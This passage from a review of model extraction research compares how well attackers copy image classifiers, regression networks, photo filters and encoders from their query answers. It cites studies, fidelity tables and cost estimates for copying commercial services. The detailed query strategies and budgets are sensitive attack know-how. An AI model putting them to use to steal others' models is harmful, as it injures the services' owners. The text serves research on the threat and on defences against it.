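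Training on the label also pulls copy A away from the target's probabilities, which it already matches. Each training step changes the copy's logits in proportion to q − p. With probabilities, all three differences are zero, so this image causes no further change. With the label, they are 0.40, −0.35 and −0.05, so training keeps raising the logit for cat, even though the target gave cat a probability of only 0.60.

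This advantage nearly disappears when the target is confident, because the two losses are almost the same for an output such as 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. Probabilities should therefore help most on ambiguous images, such as a photograph of a chair sent to a classifier for animals and vehicles. The photograph's top label is close to arbitrary, but its probabilities still show which classes the target treats as similar to it.

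### How much the probabilities help

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, showed that this kind of attack works even when the attacker knows very little about the target. They queried image classifiers with random photographs unrelated to the targets' training data and got copies that performed well, including some whose architecture differed from the target's. They estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

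They also compared full probabilities with labels, as several later papers did. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's experimental study *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), which is separate from their review of the field, cites six such comparisons, including the one in *Knockoff Nets*. Probabilities produced better copies in all six.

Oliynyk and colleagues also compiled published results for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Five of the papers report results for both full probabilities and top labels with the same number of queries. Pal and colleagues (2020), Atli and colleagues (2020) and Gong and colleagues (2021) started from real images unrelated to the task, while Sanyal and colleagues (2022) and Beetham and colleagues (2023) used synthetic images.

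| Attack | Queries | Measure | With probabilities | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 10,000 | label agreement | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| Pal and colleagues | 10,000 | label agreement | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| Atli and colleagues | 100,000 | task accuracy | 88.2% | 53.6% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | 8 million | task accuracy | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| Beetham and colleagues | 20 million | task accuracy | 91.3% | 78.7% |

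Full probabilities gave better copies than top labels in every case, by 2 to 35 percentage points. The smallest gap is uncertain, because *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* quotes 81% instead of 77.8% for the attack by Gong and colleagues with full probabilities. That gap may be small because the attack tries to reconstruct images like those in the target's training data. Such images are less ambiguous than unrelated photographs, so their labels are more informative.

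With 30,000 labels, Pal and colleagues' copy reached 78.4% agreement, slightly better than with 10,000 sets of probabilities. Hiding the probabilities therefore roughly tripled the number of queries needed, whereas for exact copies of linear models it multiplied the number by at least 13.

The gap may be smaller still when the attacker has images from the target's own training distribution, although the evidence comes from different papers. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 sets of probabilities to reach 94.0% agreement with the target, while Oliynyk and colleagues used 5,000 labels to reach 89.2%. But with 10,000 labels, the copy by Oliynyk and colleagues classified 93.1% of test images correctly, compared with 92.5% for a 2021 attack by He and colleagues that used 10,000 sets of probabilities, which suggests that a better training method can compensate for having only labels.

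### The attacker's images, budget and architecture

The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* used only labels, so they measure influences on the attack other than the type of answer. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 targets and made 180 copies of each. The targets were SimpleNet, a small network with about 5 million parameters, and two versions of ResNet-34, a standard image network with about 21 million. They trained one ResNet-34 only on CIFAR-10 and first pre-trained the other on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.

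The copies differed in architecture, query images, query budget and the method of choosing queries. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (which has the same ten classes but is harder to classify) or the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table shows results for the ResNet-34 target without pre-training.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Images: synthetic, CINIC-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 copy, 45,000 queries | 77.3%, 89.6%, 93.4% |
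| Queries: 1,000, then 45,000 | ResNet-18 copy, CIFAR-10 images | 82.5%, 93.4% |
| Copy: SimpleNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 queries | 51.0%, 82.5%, 78.7% |
| Copy: SimpleNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 images, 45,000 queries | 91.4%, 93.4%, 93.5% |
| Choice of queries: random, active learning | ResNet-18 copy, 10,000 synthetic images | 73.4%, 78.6% |

With the largest budget, the source of the images made a difference of 16 points, while the copy's architecture made a difference of only two. With 1,000 queries, the gap between architectures was 31 points, but much of that is probably due to pre-training, since the two ResNet copies had been pre-trained on ImageNet and SimpleNet hadn't. Using the target's own architecture didn't always produce the best copy, as ResNet-18 did better than ResNet-34 at 1,000 queries.

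Better synthetic images can also greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. With active learning, 10,000 labels on Stable Diffusion images produced a copy with 78.5% task accuracy, while Beetham and colleagues needed 20 million labels to reach 78.7%. Both attacks count as "data-free" because the attacker has no real images, but Stable Diffusion had been trained on a vast number of them.

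An attacker with poor images may not realise how poor the copy is. The ResNet-18 copy trained on 45,000 synthetic images agreed with the target on 92.9% of other synthetic images but only 77.3% of real test images. With CINIC-10, the attacker would instead underestimate the copy, because agreement was 77.9% on the attacker's own held-out images and 89.6% on the real test images.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) also conclude in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that access to images like the target's training data matters more than how the attacker selects queries. They tested this by modifying the targets so that a second model with different decision boundaries supplied the output whenever the original model's confidence fell below a threshold. Unfamiliar images then revealed much less about the original model, and an attacker without suitable images could make up for this only by sending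 many more queries.

They therefore argue that papers often exaggerate the threat from model extraction. An attacker who already has suitable images mainly uses the target to label them, and could pay people to do that instead. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost between $2,000 and $2,400, so an attack that sends 20 million synthetic queries would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012. If 3,000 suitable images were enough, the attacker could pay up to $0.80 per label.

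CIFAR-10 favours this argument because anyone can label a picture of a cat or a truck. Medical images need expert labels, so copying a medical model could save far more. The experiments by Shafran and colleagues also gave the attacker full probabilities, so they don't show how much worse the attacks would perform with only the top labels.

Tests on commercial services also showed that the copy's architecture has little effect on agreement. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* copied services that recognise facial expressions and return a confidence value for each one. Changing the size of a ResNet copy altered agreement by less than 0.6 points. Changing the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, raised agreement with Amazon's service from 56% to 64%. Increasing the number of queries from 256 to about 12,200 raised agreement with Microsoft's from 69% to 84%.

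Pre-training helped these image copies only slightly, but it helped text copies much more. It raised one copy of Amazon's sentiment classifier from 36% agreement to 85%. The effect of hiding probabilities on CIFAR-10, between 2 and 35 points, is therefore within the range of what attackers can gain from better images, more queries or pre-training.

### Why some targets are easier to copy

Copies reproduce a target's correct predictions much more often than its mistakes. When Oliynyk and colleagues attacked the ResNet-34 without pre-training, their best copy matched 98.4% of its correct predictions but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. A more accurate target makes fewer mistakes, so a copy can usually reach higher agreement with it.

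Agreement can exceed the target's accuracy, although they describe that accuracy as a limit. A ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet reached 91.95% agreement, while SimpleNet's accuracy was 91.76%. A copy can also be more accurate than its target. The copy that did not reproduce most of the other target's mistakes classified 96.7% of test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for that target.

In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.94 between a target model's accuracy and how closely a copy matches the target. They say this observed correlation has no solid theoretical basis. Their theory instead supports a measure they call model recovery complexity.

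They assume a very strong attacker who has the target's training images, architecture, starting weights and full probabilities. They then treat the network as if its output changed linearly with its weights, which is a good approximation for very wide networks. Under these assumptions, they prove an upper bound on how often the copy and target disagree. The bound increases with

r = Δᵀ Θ⁻¹ Δ,

where Δ lists how much training changed the target's outputs on its training images. Θ contains the neural tangent kernel for every pair of images, which measures how strongly changing the output for one image also changes it for the other.

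In this approximation, r is the squared size of the smallest weight change that could produce those output changes. For example, if a network has one weight and one training image, and increasing the weight by 1 raises the output by 2, then Θ is 2², or 4. If training raised the output by 6, the weight must have moved by 3, and r is 6²/4 = 9. A larger r suggests that the attacker has more to reproduce.

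They also prove that the copy's error rate is at most the target's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If the target is wrong on 4% of images and the copy disagrees with it on 5%, the copy is wrong on at most 9%, because it errs only where the target is wrong or the two disagree.

Zhang and colleagues used each measure to predict which of two models would be easier to copy, testing 16 architectures and five data sets. For models from different architecture families, predictions based on the target's accuracy were right 90% of the time, and those based on r only 55%. Within a family, predictions based on accuracy were right 54% of the time, and those based on r 89%. For example, across three ResNets of increasing depth, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.4%, while agreement with the copy fell from 81.4% to 80.3%.

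They then applied a predictor that combined both measures, trained on attacks using probabilities, to attacks using only labels. It was still right for 92% of pairs. Hiding the probabilities makes copying harder, but the same models seem to remain the easier ones to copy.

### What high label agreement can hide

Two copies can each agree with the target on most inputs but make different mistakes. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) investigates how much copies can differ from each other when they agree with the target about equally often.

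They copied classifiers for census records, medical images and financial text, using the Knockoff Nets method and a second standard attack. They then made thousands of variants of each copy by applying dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's units. For the census and medical data, they made 5,000 variants at each of ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%.

On chest X-rays, agreement with the target stayed close to 96%. But for 30% to 74% of the images, depending on the dropout rate, at least one variant gave a different label than the original copy did. Baltz and colleagues call this share the ambiguity, and conclude that high agreement doesn't make a copy interchangeable with its target.

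Ambiguity grows with the number of variants, so the ambiguity figures are less alarming than they sound. If each of 5,000 variants changed the label on a random 0.1% of images, more than 99% of the images would get a different label at least once. On one census task, ambiguity reached 100% even though each variant differed from the original copy on only a tiny share of people.

The largest disagreement between the original copy and any one variant stayed below 4.4% on the X-rays. On the census data, where the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, it reached 8% to 10%, even at low dropout rates. Some census variants also treated racial groups differently, although their overall agreement with the target was similar. A copy used to make decisions about people could therefore treat some of them differently than the original service would.

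All the variants came from altering one copy, so the experiment doesn't show how much separate attacks would differ. Baltz and colleagues expect the true variation to be larger, because they explored only models close to that copy. But an attacker would normally use the copy with dropout switched off, so some of this variation might never appear in practice.

The variants' probabilities also differed, sometimes considerably. On a set of retinal scans, they varied substantially even though the variants' labels matched the target's about 92% of the time. In a copy of a regression model, such differences would count as errors.

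### How little of the evidence concerns regression

The focus on classifiers affects which models researchers attack and how they measure success. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, of which 47 studied image classifiers, and 38 of those used CIFAR-10. The other 50 papers include work on object detectors, text classifiers, language models, recommender systems and autonomous driving. Some of these models return numbers, but Oliynyk and colleagues consider the work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate attacks.

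Even the image-classifier papers are hard to compare because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. The review sorts them into 24 combinations of attacker knowledge. The most common combination has at most 11 papers, and a quarter have none.

The comparison between probabilities and labels also has no direct equivalent for regression. A classification service can hide its probabilities and still return the label that customers want. A regression service has to return its numeric prediction, so an attacker training a copy always gets a number.

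## Neural networks that predict a single number

A copy may learn less from the number a regression service returns than from a classifier's probabilities. This argument comes from research on knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", usually to run on cheaper hardware. Extraction by training works in much the same way, except that the teacher belongs to someone else.

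### What a single number leaves out

A classifier's probabilities show its chosen label and also which classes it treats as similar, such as cars and trucks. Researchers call this extra information dark knowledge. *Distilling Knowledge From a Deep Pose Regressor Network* (Saputra, Gusmao and colleagues, 2019) points out that regression lacks this advantage. If a network values a house at $310,000, the number doesn't show whether the network also found $250,000 plausible.

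*Distributional Correlation–Aware Knowledge Distillation for Stock Trading Volume Prediction* (2022) concludes that the teacher's forecast can't give the student any more information than the true value does, because both are single numbers.

With a classifier, the attacker can also amplify the small probabilities by dividing the logits a₁ to a_K by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

pₖ = exp(aₖ/T) / (exp(a₁/T) + … + exp(a_K/T)).

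Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a car logits of 10 for car, 5 for truck and 0 for cat. At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the difference between truck and cat has almost no effect on training. At T = 4, they are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. A regression network has no softmax, and dividing a predicted price by four only changes its units.

An attacker who already knows the true values has even less to gain. This is common in forecasting, because anyone who records the weather can compare yesterday's forecast with what happened. The target's forecast is then a less accurate version of a number the attacker already has. Unlike a probability, which can be wrong by at most 1, a regression prediction can be wrong by any amount, so a copy trained to match a wildly wrong prediction may get worse.

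### When the target's answer is still useful

This argument compares the target's answer with the true answer, but most extraction attackers don't have the true answer. They can use the target's answer or none at all. An attacker who wants fidelity needs the target's answer even if they have the true one, because the true answer alone doesn't reveal the target's mistakes.

Even an attacker who wants only accuracy may prefer the target's predictions to true values, which are often noisy. Suppose the sale prices of similar houses have a standard deviation of $30,000 around a typical value, and the target's estimates of that value are off by about $10,000. The attacker would have to average nine sales to match the accuracy of one prediction. This advantage is limited because averaging many sales removes their noise, but sending more queries doesn't remove a systematic error in the target.

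Results from distillation also suggest that a teacher's numerical predictions can help a student learn. Saputra and colleagues' network estimates a camera's position and orientation. Although they argued that regression lacks the usual advantage of distillation, they got very poor results when they trained the student only on the true values. To fix this, they made the student imitate the teacher more closely on examples where the teacher was accurate. Zhou and Chiam (2023) report in *Synthetic data generation method for data-free knowledge distillation in regression neural networks* that this student came close to the teacher's performance with less than a tenth of its parameters.

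*An Efficient Method of Training Small Models for Regression Problems with Knowledge Distillation* (Takamoto, Morishita and Imaoka, 2020) uses differences between the teacher's predictions and the recorded training values to identify values that are probably wrong, and keeps these outliers from distorting the student.

The 2023 survey *Teacher-Student Architecture for Knowledge Distillation* lists the form of dark knowledge in regression as an open research question.

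### An attack on recurrent networks

*Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara, 2020) describes attacks on a classifier and a regression model. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds part of each result into the next step. Both targets were LSTMs, recurrent networks designed to retain information over many steps. The attacker trained simpler recurrent networks, and in some tests LSTMs, as copies.

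The classifier recognised MNIST digits, which it received one row of pixels at a time. Takemura and colleagues divided 55,000 training images into five equal parts. They trained the target on four parts and gave the attacker the fifth, along with its true labels, so the attacker had a quarter as many images as the target.

The target returned logits after every row, so the attacker didn't have to rely on its final answer. The target's accuracy began to rise around row 21, and training on the logits from that point produced a copy with 95% accuracy. The best simple copy used a temperature of 16 and reached 97.5%, compared with 97.3% for the target. Takemura and colleagues say an attacker who saw only the final answer couldn't have reached 97.5%.

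The paper also reports 99.69% accuracy for an LSTM copy trained on the same number of images. At that accuracy, the copy would have made just over a ninth as many errors as the target. The paper credits the copy's more complex architecture, but the target was also an LSTM, so this explanation is incomplete.

The regression model forecast air quality. It took 72 hours of readings for temperature, humidity and four pollution sensors and predicted all six values for the next hour, so each query returned six numbers rather than one. Takemura and colleagues trained it on ten months of data from 2004 and tested it on data from early 2005, where it reached an R² of 0.899. The attacker had data from three or six of those ten months, including the true values. With three months, a copy reached an R² of 0.872.

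A copy trained on data from October to December did well, but one trained on data from July to September did badly, even with queries to the target. The test period began in January, so the first copy may have done better because its training data was closer to the test conditions.

Takemura and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, a way to exploit forecasts. Because the model predicts the same six values it takes as input, an attacker with data up to 30 June could request a forecast for the first hour of 1 July, add it to the input and request the next hour. Repeating this would produce months of artificial data. But errors in each forecast would carry into the next, so the later data might be of little use.

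### A loss that hardly uses the target

The regression attack used a teacher-bounded loss, which Guobin Chen and colleagues devised in 2017 for distilling object detectors. This loss sets the teacher's error as the level the student's error should fall below, so the student doesn't have to copy the teacher's bad predictions.

Let y be the true value, t the target's prediction and s the copy's. For a single output, the teacher-bounded term is

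L_b = (s − y)² if (s − y)² + m > (t − y)², and 0 otherwise.

The attacker chooses the margin m. A penalty applies until the copy's squared error is smaller than the target's by at least m. Takemura and colleagues multiply this penalty by a weight v and add it to the smooth L1 loss, which equals 0.5(s − y)² for errors smaller than 1 and |s − y| − 0.5 for larger ones. This keeps a single large error from dominating that part of the loss.

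Suppose the true temperature is 20 °C and the target predicts 22 °C, so its squared error is 4. With m = 1 and v = 1, the loss for four possible predictions is:

| Copy's prediction | Squared error | Teacher-bounded term | Smooth L1 loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| 22 °C | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 21 °C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A copy that matches the target exactly has a loss of 5.5, while one that gives the true value has a loss of zero. Training with this loss therefore moves the copy towards the true value rather than the target's prediction. The target's prediction affects only whether the extra penalty applies.

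With a large margin, the target has no effect on the loss. If m were 5 in the example, m alone would exceed the target's squared error, so the condition would hold for every possible prediction. The extra term would then always be the squared distance from the true value, and the attacker could calculate the whole loss without querying the target.

Takemura and colleagues found that m stopped affecting the results above about 5. For copies with an R² above 0.85, it made no difference at any setting. They say this is because training had already converged. But it also means the best copies scored no better when the target's answers could influence the loss than when they couldn't.

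Copies trained with the combined loss scored higher than copies trained only on the true values. However, the attack trained each copy for 10,000 steps on the true values and then for another 10,000 with the combined loss. The improvement may have come from the extra training or the different loss rather than from information from the target.

The R² of 0.872 may therefore mainly show how well a network can forecast after three months of real measurements. That fits the claim that an attacker with true values gains little from a regression model. The result isn't evidence about an attacker without true values, who couldn't use this loss because every term in it contains the true value y.

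### Why the two results cannot be ranked

On MNIST, the copy slightly outperformed its target, while the air-quality copy fell a little short. It would be easy to conclude that the regression model resisted copying better, but the two attacks differed in almost every respect:

- The MNIST attacker had a random sample of images that the target hadn't seen in training. The air-quality attacker had one season of the target's own training data.
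- The MNIST target returned ten logits after each row, and the attacker trained the copy to match them. The air-quality target returned six numbers, and the attacker used them only to decide when the penalty applied.
- The MNIST score is the share of digits classified correctly, and the air-quality score is R².

Both scores also measure task accuracy, which for the regression model reveals surprisingly little about fidelity.

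The MNIST copy and its target had error rates of 2.5% and 2.7%, so they must agree on at least 94.8% of labels. Takemura and colleagues didn't report the actual agreement.

An R² of 0.899 means the target's typical error is 0.32 standard deviations of the true values, since √(1 − 0.899) ≈ 0.32. The copy's typical error is 0.36. Their predictions could differ by as little as about 0.04 standard deviations, if both models always err in the same direction, or as much as about 0.68, if they always err in opposite directions. Assuming the target's predictions vary about as much as the true values, the R² between copy and target could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.998.

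### Copying regression networks without real data

Zhou and Chiam tested a setting closer to ordinary extraction, because the student network learned only from the teacher network's outputs for artificial inputs. They wanted to compress models whose training data was no longer available. They used seven public regression data sets, with a 500-unit teacher and a 25- or 50-unit student.

Zhou and Chiam compared three ways of creating inputs. The simplest draws each feature at random from a normal distribution. The second, which Kang and Kang introduced for regression in 2021, trains another network, called a generator, to produce inputs for which the student's and teacher's predictions differ. The third, Zhou and Chiam's own, starts with random inputs and moves them two small steps in the direction that most increases the squared difference between the two predictions. The second and third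 methods also mixed in ordinary random inputs, which received more weight as training progressed.

The table shows the typical error against the true values for the 50-unit students. All outputs are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.2 corresponds to an R² of about 0.96.

| Data set | Inputs | Teacher | Random inputs | Generator | Zhou and Chiam's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
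| Compactiv | 21 | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Cpusmall | 12 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| CTScan | 384 | 0.103 | 0.198 | 0.146 | 0.132 |
| Indoorloc | 520 | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| Mv | 10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Pole | 26 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| Puma32h | 32 | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.252 |

The random-input column is the most relevant to extraction because an attacker can use that method against any service that returns its prediction. As tested here, the other two methods also need the teacher's gradients (how its output changes with each input), which a prediction service doesn't normally return.

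Random inputs worked well on five of the seven data sets, where the student's error was at most 15% higher than the teacher's. On Puma32h, the student's error was slightly lower than the teacher's, so a copy of a regression model, like a copy of a classifier, can be more accurate than its target. On CTScan, it was almost twice the teacher's.

Some of these errors are small enough to guarantee high fidelity. On Mv, the typical errors of teacher and student add up to less than 0.05, so the two models typically differ by less than that. The R² between them would be at least about 0.998. This is good evidence that an attacker can closely copy some neural regressors from their single-number outputs alone.

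With these settings, the attack needed about two million teacher answers per student, which would cost $200 at Amazon's old price. Zhou and Chiam used real examples to choose the best version of each student during training, so an attacker with no real data might do worse.

### Digits and proteins

The method did much worse on images. Zhou and Chiam turned MNIST into a regression problem by training a network to predict the digit as a number, so a picture of a 3 should return 3.0. The teacher's average error was 0.16. Students trained on random images had an average error of 1.55, and those trained with the generator had an average error of 2.42, hardly better than the 2.5 from always answering 4.5. Zhou and Chiam's own method reduced the average error to 1.18, but its student would still often have been off by a whole digit.

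Although this generator failed, a similar one has worked for classifiers. According to Zhou and Chiam, Micaelli and Storkey had earlier used one to train image classifiers almost as well as with the original data. This contrast is some of the better evidence that regression models are harder to copy than classifiers, but the two experiments used different images, networks and amounts of training.

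The settings that worked best suggest that realistic inputs matter more than inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. For each artificial image, Zhou and Chiam picked a random digit and adjusted the image until the teacher's prediction was close to it. They gave this goal a million times as much weight as increasing the disagreement. The resulting images looked more like handwriting, which fits the finding for image classifiers that the attacker's images matter a great deal.

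Zhou and Chiam also copied a model that predicts how soluble a protein is, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the proportions of its 20 amino acids. Many biology tools of this kind run on public servers that accept queries but don't release the model. The target was a support vector machine, and this attack used only its outputs. The researchers found inputs on which the target and the copy disagreed by using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising inputs.

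The target's typical error was 0.250. The copy's was 0.287 with random inputs and 0.267 with the evolutionary search. Zhou and Chiam compare these with an error of 0.43 for random guesses. That figure implies an error of about 0.32 for always answering 0.5, which is a harder baseline to beat. Measured against this baseline, the copy achieved a little under half of the target's improvement with random inputs and about three-quarters with the search. The random inputs relied on averages and spreads from the real training data, which an attacker would have to estimate from public sources.

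### The nearest thing to a matched test

A short search up to October 2026 found no study of extraction attacks on both neural regressors and classifiers under matched conditions. The search didn't cover pricing, medical, molecular or sensor models separately, so such a study may exist.

The closest evidence comes from Samuelson, who ran a 500-query attack on eight predictors and measured fidelity with R² for all of them. The main purpose was to test VEIL, Samuelson's own privacy system, which compresses private data before sending it to the predictor. Samuelson compared VEIL with a system that used differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person.

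| Data | Answer | R² with differential privacy | R² with VEIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames Housing | number | 0.987 | 0.947 |
| YearPredictionMSD (song release year) | number | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| E2006 (company filings) | number | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | class | 0.669 | 0.384 |
| Fashion-MNIST | class | 0.560 | 0.451 |
| Home Credit | class | 1.000 | 0.694 |
| CC Default | class | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| CBIS-DDSM (mammograms) | class | 0.983 | 0.166 |

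All three regression models were easy to copy, with scores of at least 0.947, while the classifiers' scores ranged from 0.166 to 1.000. Taken at face value, this suggests that regression models are easier to copy.

Whether a model predicts a number or a class probably explains only part of the difference. With differential privacy, the two credit classifiers and the mammogram classifier scored about as high as the regression models. Only the two image classifiers with ten classes scored much lower, and they had more outputs for the attacker to reproduce. Samuelson attributes the high scores to simple targets. Many of the VEIL predictors were nearly linear and took as few as two compressed inputs, so 500 queries were more than enough.

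That doesn't explain the low VEIL scores for Home Credit and the mammograms. Those scores may be low because the classifiers' probabilities varied little, which lowers R² even when the copy's errors are small.

Samuelson used a single query budget, so the results also don't show how much harder some models were to copy than others. For example, the MNIST copy might have needed 1,000 queries or 100,000 to reach the same fidelity as the other copies. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many each attack needs to reach the same fidelity.

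Attacks on models that use tabular data (rows of measurements, as in many price and risk models) have also focused on classifiers. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) tested its method on four data sets, all with two classes. The method divides each feature into ranges within which the target's predictions stay similar, then creates queries that cover every pair of ranges about equally often. It produced the best copies in 14 of 16 tests. The method could probably work on a regression model too, because the ranges could be based on similar predicted numbers instead of similar probabilities.

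*First to Possess His Statistics* (Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues, 2021) created queries from published statistics, such as the average and spread of people's heights or incomes. Its targets were again all classifiers, including medical ones. But the attacker creates these queries without using the target's answers, so the same queries would work on a regression service. Zhou and Chiam generated their random inputs in a similar way, and these were enough to make a good copy on most of their tabular data sets.

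## Models that return images, embeddings or word scores

The regression models in the previous section returned one number per query, or six for the air-quality forecast. If such a model is hard to copy, the reason may be that each answer contains little information, rather than that the answer is a real number. Models that return hundreds or thousands of numbers per query help separate these explanations. Some of them, such as photo filters, are regression models, while others, such as language models, are classifiers.

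### Photo filters

An image-translation model turns one picture into another, for example by making a photograph look like a painting. It predicts colour values, so it is a regression model with a very large output. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values.

Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021), in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, describe the first extraction attack on models of this kind. They attacked three:

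- a model that gives landscape photographs the style of Claude Monet
- a model that turns selfies into anime characters
- a model that enlarges a small picture to four times its width and height and fills in the missing detail

They trained all three targets themselves. The selfie model had the same architecture and training data as the model on a public website. They didn't attack the website itself because of its terms of service.

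In one respect, the attacker's job was easier than the owner's. Monet never painted the scenes in the training photographs, so the target model had to learn his style from separate collections of photographs and paintings. An attacker who sends photographs to the service gets back a Monet-style version of each one, and can train a copy on these pairs without needing any Monet paintings.

The attacks used 14,034 photographs for the Monet model, 162,770 for the selfie-to-anime model and 2,650 for the enlarger. The Monet copy stopped improving after about three-quarters of its photographs and the anime copy after about half, while the enlarger's copy was still improving when the attack ended. Using a price of $0.016 per picture, Szyller and colleagues estimated the cost at about $160 for the Monet model, $1,250 for the selfie-to-anime model and $50 for the enlarger.

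They compared the two style models with their copies using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The FID uses an existing image network to turn each picture into a list of features, then measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in those features. A lower FID means the two sets are more similar.

| Style | Test photographs | Target and real examples | Copy and real examples | Copy and target |
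|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 751 | 58.1 | 61.6 | 42.9 |
| Monet | 4,319 | 49.6 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Anime | 100 | 69.0 | 108.7 | 106.6 |
| Anime | 13,233 | 56.1 | 69.4 | 19.7 |

The anime copy looks poor on the first test set and good on the second. FID tends to be higher for small sets, which may explain part of the gap. The attacker also queried the target with photographs of celebrities, which are probably closer to the images of public figures in the larger set than to ordinary selfies.

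Because the FID compares whole sets of images, a copy can score well while turning each selfie into a different character than the target does. Szyller and colleagues give an example where both models produce a convincing anime face, but with different features. Such a copy would still be useful to a thief, but it fails on fidelity because its outputs don't match the target's.

For the enlarger, the copy's pictures typically differed from the target's by about 15 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel on one test set and 24 on the other, going by the average signal-to-noise ratios. If the pixels have a standard deviation of 60 levels, these errors correspond to an R² of about 0.94 and 0.84. However, stretching the small picture would also get most pixels roughly right. So the attacker can predict much of the output before sending the query, and the answer contains far less new information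 than its number of values suggests.

### What people saw

Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 people to rate the styled pictures from 1 to 5 for how much they looked like a Monet painting or an anime version of the original. For each style, participants saw ten pictures from the target and ten from the copy.

On a five-point scale, the anime pictures averaged 3.11 for the target and 3.08 for the copy, with no detectable difference. The Monet pictures averaged 3.20 and 2.91, a gap that chance would produce about twice in 100 million such studies. Szyller and colleagues still call both copies equivalent to their targets because the differences fell within a limit they had set at about half a point, which is generous for this scale.

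The ratings measure task accuracy, because participants judged whether a picture had the right style, not whether it matched the target's version of the same photograph. The ratings also conflict with the FID results, in which the Monet copy was closer to its target than the anime copy was.

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation*, made closer copies than the earlier attack, with fewer queries. They penalised differences in fine detail and used a training method that favours weights that still work when changed slightly. On a model that turns horses into zebras, the FID between copy and target fell from 75.7 with the earlier attack to 57.9 with theirs. Their attack did better with 2,000 to 3,000 queries than the earlier one did with 4,000 to 5,000.

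They also copied three cartoon filters sold by Imglarger and Baidu, using 2,000 photographs for each. At Imglarger's listed price of $0.09 per picture, copying one filter would cost $180. The FID between the copies' outputs and the services' outputs ranged from 52 to 65, but the test sets had only 150 or 200 pictures, so these scores aren't comparable with the 15.4 and 19.7 above.

Mi and colleagues point out that an image-translation model has no decision boundary to guide an attacker's choice of queries, so nobody knows which pictures reveal the most about it. A large output doesn't remove this disadvantage.

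### Encoders

An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gives similar inputs similar embeddings. Customers use embeddings to search large collections or to train their own small classifiers. OpenAI and Cohere were selling access to encoders by 2022.

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) attacked image encoders that returned embeddings of 512 or 2,048 numbers. Training such an encoder requires no labels, because it works by moving the embeddings of altered versions of the same picture, such as cropped or recoloured ones, closer together. The attacker sends pictures to the encoder and trains a copy to produce the same embeddings.

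Dziedzic and colleagues tested a copied encoder by freezing it, training a linear classifier on its embeddings and measuring how often the classifier was right. This is another measure of task accuracy, so two encoders can score equally well even if their embeddings are very different.

One of their experiments comes close to a matched comparison of numbers and labels, because both attacks target services built on the same CIFAR-10 encoder. In the first attack, the service returns the embedding. In the second, the owner has added a final layer that sorts pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the attacker learns from the classifier's answers. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of everyday objects) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

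| Model | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Copy trained on embeddings | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Copy trained on the classifier's answers | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |

The embeddings produced a better copy on all three tasks. The 31-point gap on house numbers is unsurprising, since copying an object classifier doesn't require learning much about digits. The nine-point gap on CIFAR-10 is fairer evidence. Even there, it isn't clear that both attacks used the same number of queries, and Dziedzic and colleagues describe the classifier's answers as labels in one place and as labels, probabilities or logits in another.

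The attacker's training method can matter more than this. After 200,000 queries to an encoder trained on ImageNet, copies trained to minimise the squared error reached 56.1% on CIFAR-10, while copies trained with a contrastive loss reached 79.0%. A contrastive loss trains the copy to place its embedding of a picture closer to the target's embedding of that picture than to the target's embeddings of other pictures.

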